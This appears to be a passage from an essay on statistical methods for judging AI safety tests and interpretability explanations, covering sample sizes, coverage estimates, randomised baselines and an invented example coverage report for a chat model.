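Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a series of tests without a failure should change our beliefs. Suppose we think failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 are equally likely. After 520 tests without a failure, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50 to 44 percent. If the two rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result would lower the probability of the higher rate to 7 percent. Kaur concludes that current safety benchmarks are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

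A proof can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) describes a program that gets an input below 50 about 99.43 percent of the time. Software can prove that the program always works on those inputs, so only the other 0.57 percent need testing. Each test there is as informative as about 176 tests on ordinary inputs. If 3,000 such tests find no failures, the overall failure rate is at most about 6 in a million, a result that would otherwise take more than 500,000 tests. Doing this for explanations would require a proof that they are accurate on most inputs, but the provable guarantees for circuits described earlier apply only to small image classifiers.

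### Sampling rare groups and weighting by harm

Suppose 1 percent of requests use disguised spelling, and a method explains 40 percent of those and 90 percent of the rest. A random sample of 1,000 requests would contain only about 10 with disguised spelling, too few for a useful estimate of how many of them the method explains. Researchers could instead test 500 of each kind and weight the results by how common each kind is. Overall coverage is then 0.99 × 90 + 0.01 × 40 = 89.5 percent, whereas an unweighted average would give 65 percent.

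*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) surveys ways to divide a limited testing budget, including versions of Neyman allocation, which makes each group's sample size proportional to its share of the inputs multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. Neyman allocation would assign only 16 of 1,000 tests to disguised spelling. That division is best for estimating overall coverage, but learning about this rare group requires setting a minimum sample size for it.

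Researchers can also weight inputs by how much harm an unexplained failure could cause. If each request with disguised spelling counts 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, coverage falls from 89.5 to about 45 percent. People will disagree about these weights, so it is better to publish coverage for each group and let readers choose the weights.

Rare-event sampling may help find the rare group when nobody knows in advance what it looks like. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly shifts effort toward partly written texts that seem more likely to lead to a rare outcome. The method doesn't require training a second model to produce such texts, as importance sampling often does. Angell and colleagues note that importance sampling also requires the second model to be able to produce every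 text the original can. Otherwise, the estimate leaves out the texts it can't produce.

Researchers may also test more heavily where they suspect failures, or stop testing once the results look good. Ordinary confidence intervals aren't reliable in either case. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives bounds on average fidelity that remain valid under both practices, as long as researchers state the distributions of inputs and interventions.

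### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis tested so many brain regions that, by chance, some seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results in AI, where many methods find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights. In one test, a simple classifier predicted with some success whether sentences from film reviews were positive, using the activations of a random network.

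The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the model the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. They would also report the remaining average error, called the residual risk, and how uncertain their results are. They would then run the same method on altered networks, such as ones with some of the weights randomised. If the real network scores higher than each of 20 randomised ones, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5 percent.

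Residual risk is an average, so it could hide a tail of poorly explained inputs. To count those inputs, we can define the error as 0 if an explanation is within the limit ε and 1 if it isn't. If each input can have its own explanation of up to s parts, the lowest possible residual risk is exactly 1 − C(s, ε), where C(s, ε) is the coverage. Researchers should report coverage with a confidence interval and a baseline, such as the coverage of randomly chosen parts.

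*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* focuses more on cases where several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as Oskin and Chen and colleagues found with sufficient sets of parts. Measuring the same thing on more inputs may not show which explanation is right, so the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits. A less demanding option is to repeat the search from different starting points and report how much the results overlap.

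The paper doesn't require a coverage figure for exploratory research, which produces hypotheses rather than testing them. A case study that makes no claim about other predictions doesn't need one either.

### A worked report

Suppose a company says of its chat model, "Our method explains the model's predictions with just 34 parts on average." The table shows what a full report on this invented method might contain.

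| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Inputs | 2,000 predictions, one from each of 2,000 random user conversations in one month; a further 1,000 from conversations flagged by a safety filter, which make up 2% of the total |
| Unit | One token |
| Fidelity | Total variation distance of at most 0.10, with all other parts at their average values |
| Size budget | 100 parts, each an attention head or MLP neuron at one position |
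| Coverage, all conversations | 1,628 of 2,000, or 81.4% (95% confidence interval: 79.7% to 83.1%) |
| Coverage, flagged conversations | 510 of 1,000, or 51% (48% to 54%) |
| Explanation size | Median 30; 95th percentile 2,600; 99th percentile above 10,000, where the search stopped |
| Error with 100 parts | Median 0.04; 95th percentile 0.38; 99th percentile at most 0.78 (95% confidence) |
| Worst case found | Error of 0.97 on a request in disguised spelling, after an automated search tried 50,000 edited prompts |
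| Baseline | 100 random parts meet the error limit on 3% of inputs |
| Stability | Two searches on the same prediction typically share 35% of their combined parts |
| Examples shown | Six random predictions, plus those at the 95th and 99th percentiles of size |

The average of 34 parts covers only the 1,628 predictions that fit the budget. The average over all 2,000 must be at least 130, because 5 percent of them need 2,600 parts or more. Many of the failures miss by a wide margin, since one prediction in 20 still has an error of at least 0.38 with 100 parts. The same binomial calculation as before gives the bound on the 99th percentile as the 13th-largest error in the sample of 2,000, which is 0.78.

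A safety team would probably care most about the flagged conversations, where the method explains only about half of the predictions. Because total variation distance can miss a small chance of a harmful reply, the team could also require each explanation to estimate the probability of starting such a reply to within a factor of two. If 430 of the 510 explanations met this requirement, coverage for flagged conversations would fall to 43 percent.

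The company could still summarise the results in one sentence: "With up to 100 parts, our method reproduces 81 percent of next-token predictions in user conversations to within 0.10, but only 51 percent in flagged conversations."

### Objections to the standard

Measuring coverage can take a lot of computing, such as the 66 days for Kervadec and colleagues' method. Testing one explanation size on 1,049 passages, instead of 26 sizes on 5,000, would cut that to about half a day, if every size takes equally long to test. Those 1,049 passages are enough to estimate coverage for one size budget and to bound the 99th percentile of the error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that researchers can often reuse stored activations to estimate uncertainty, and that some comparisons with altered networks need at most one extra run of the model.

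Measuring human understanding takes more work. At an hour per attribution graph, one person would need two and a half weeks to study 100 random predictions, but the result would be a much better estimate than an informal impression.

Another objection is that any threshold is arbitrary. Dembinsky and colleagues found that few measures of explanation quality have clear thresholds, and they suggest comparing results with simple or random baselines. A plot of coverage at several error limits lets readers choose their own limit. For the headline figure, researchers should fix the limits before they see the results, or they could pick the ones that make the method look best. Dembinsky and colleagues also mention Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it. If methods are trained to meet a limit of 0.10, researchers should also test them with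 a different measure of error.

Worst cases may reflect noise rather than a fault in the explanation, because the largest of many measurements is likely to include some upward error. If 1,000 measurements each have random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the largest upward error is typically about 0.065. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring the worst inputs again, with a new search and different replacement values for the parts they switch off. Testing more inputs can raise the maximum but never lower it, so percentiles are better for comparing methods. The worst case is useful mainly as a lead for further investigation. Ray and Thakkar point out that a single software failure proves that failure is possible but doesn't show how often it happens.

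Finally, people may use a model differently after its release. Developers can partly correct the overall coverage figure for this if they have separate figures for each group. In the invented report, if the share of flagged conversations rose from 2 to 20 percent, overall coverage would fall from 81 to about 76 percent. This calculation assumes that coverage within each group stays the same, so developers would need to take new samples from time to time. Even frequent sampling wouldn't give a reliable coverage figure for attackers, who can switch to a new kind of input as soon as they find one that works.
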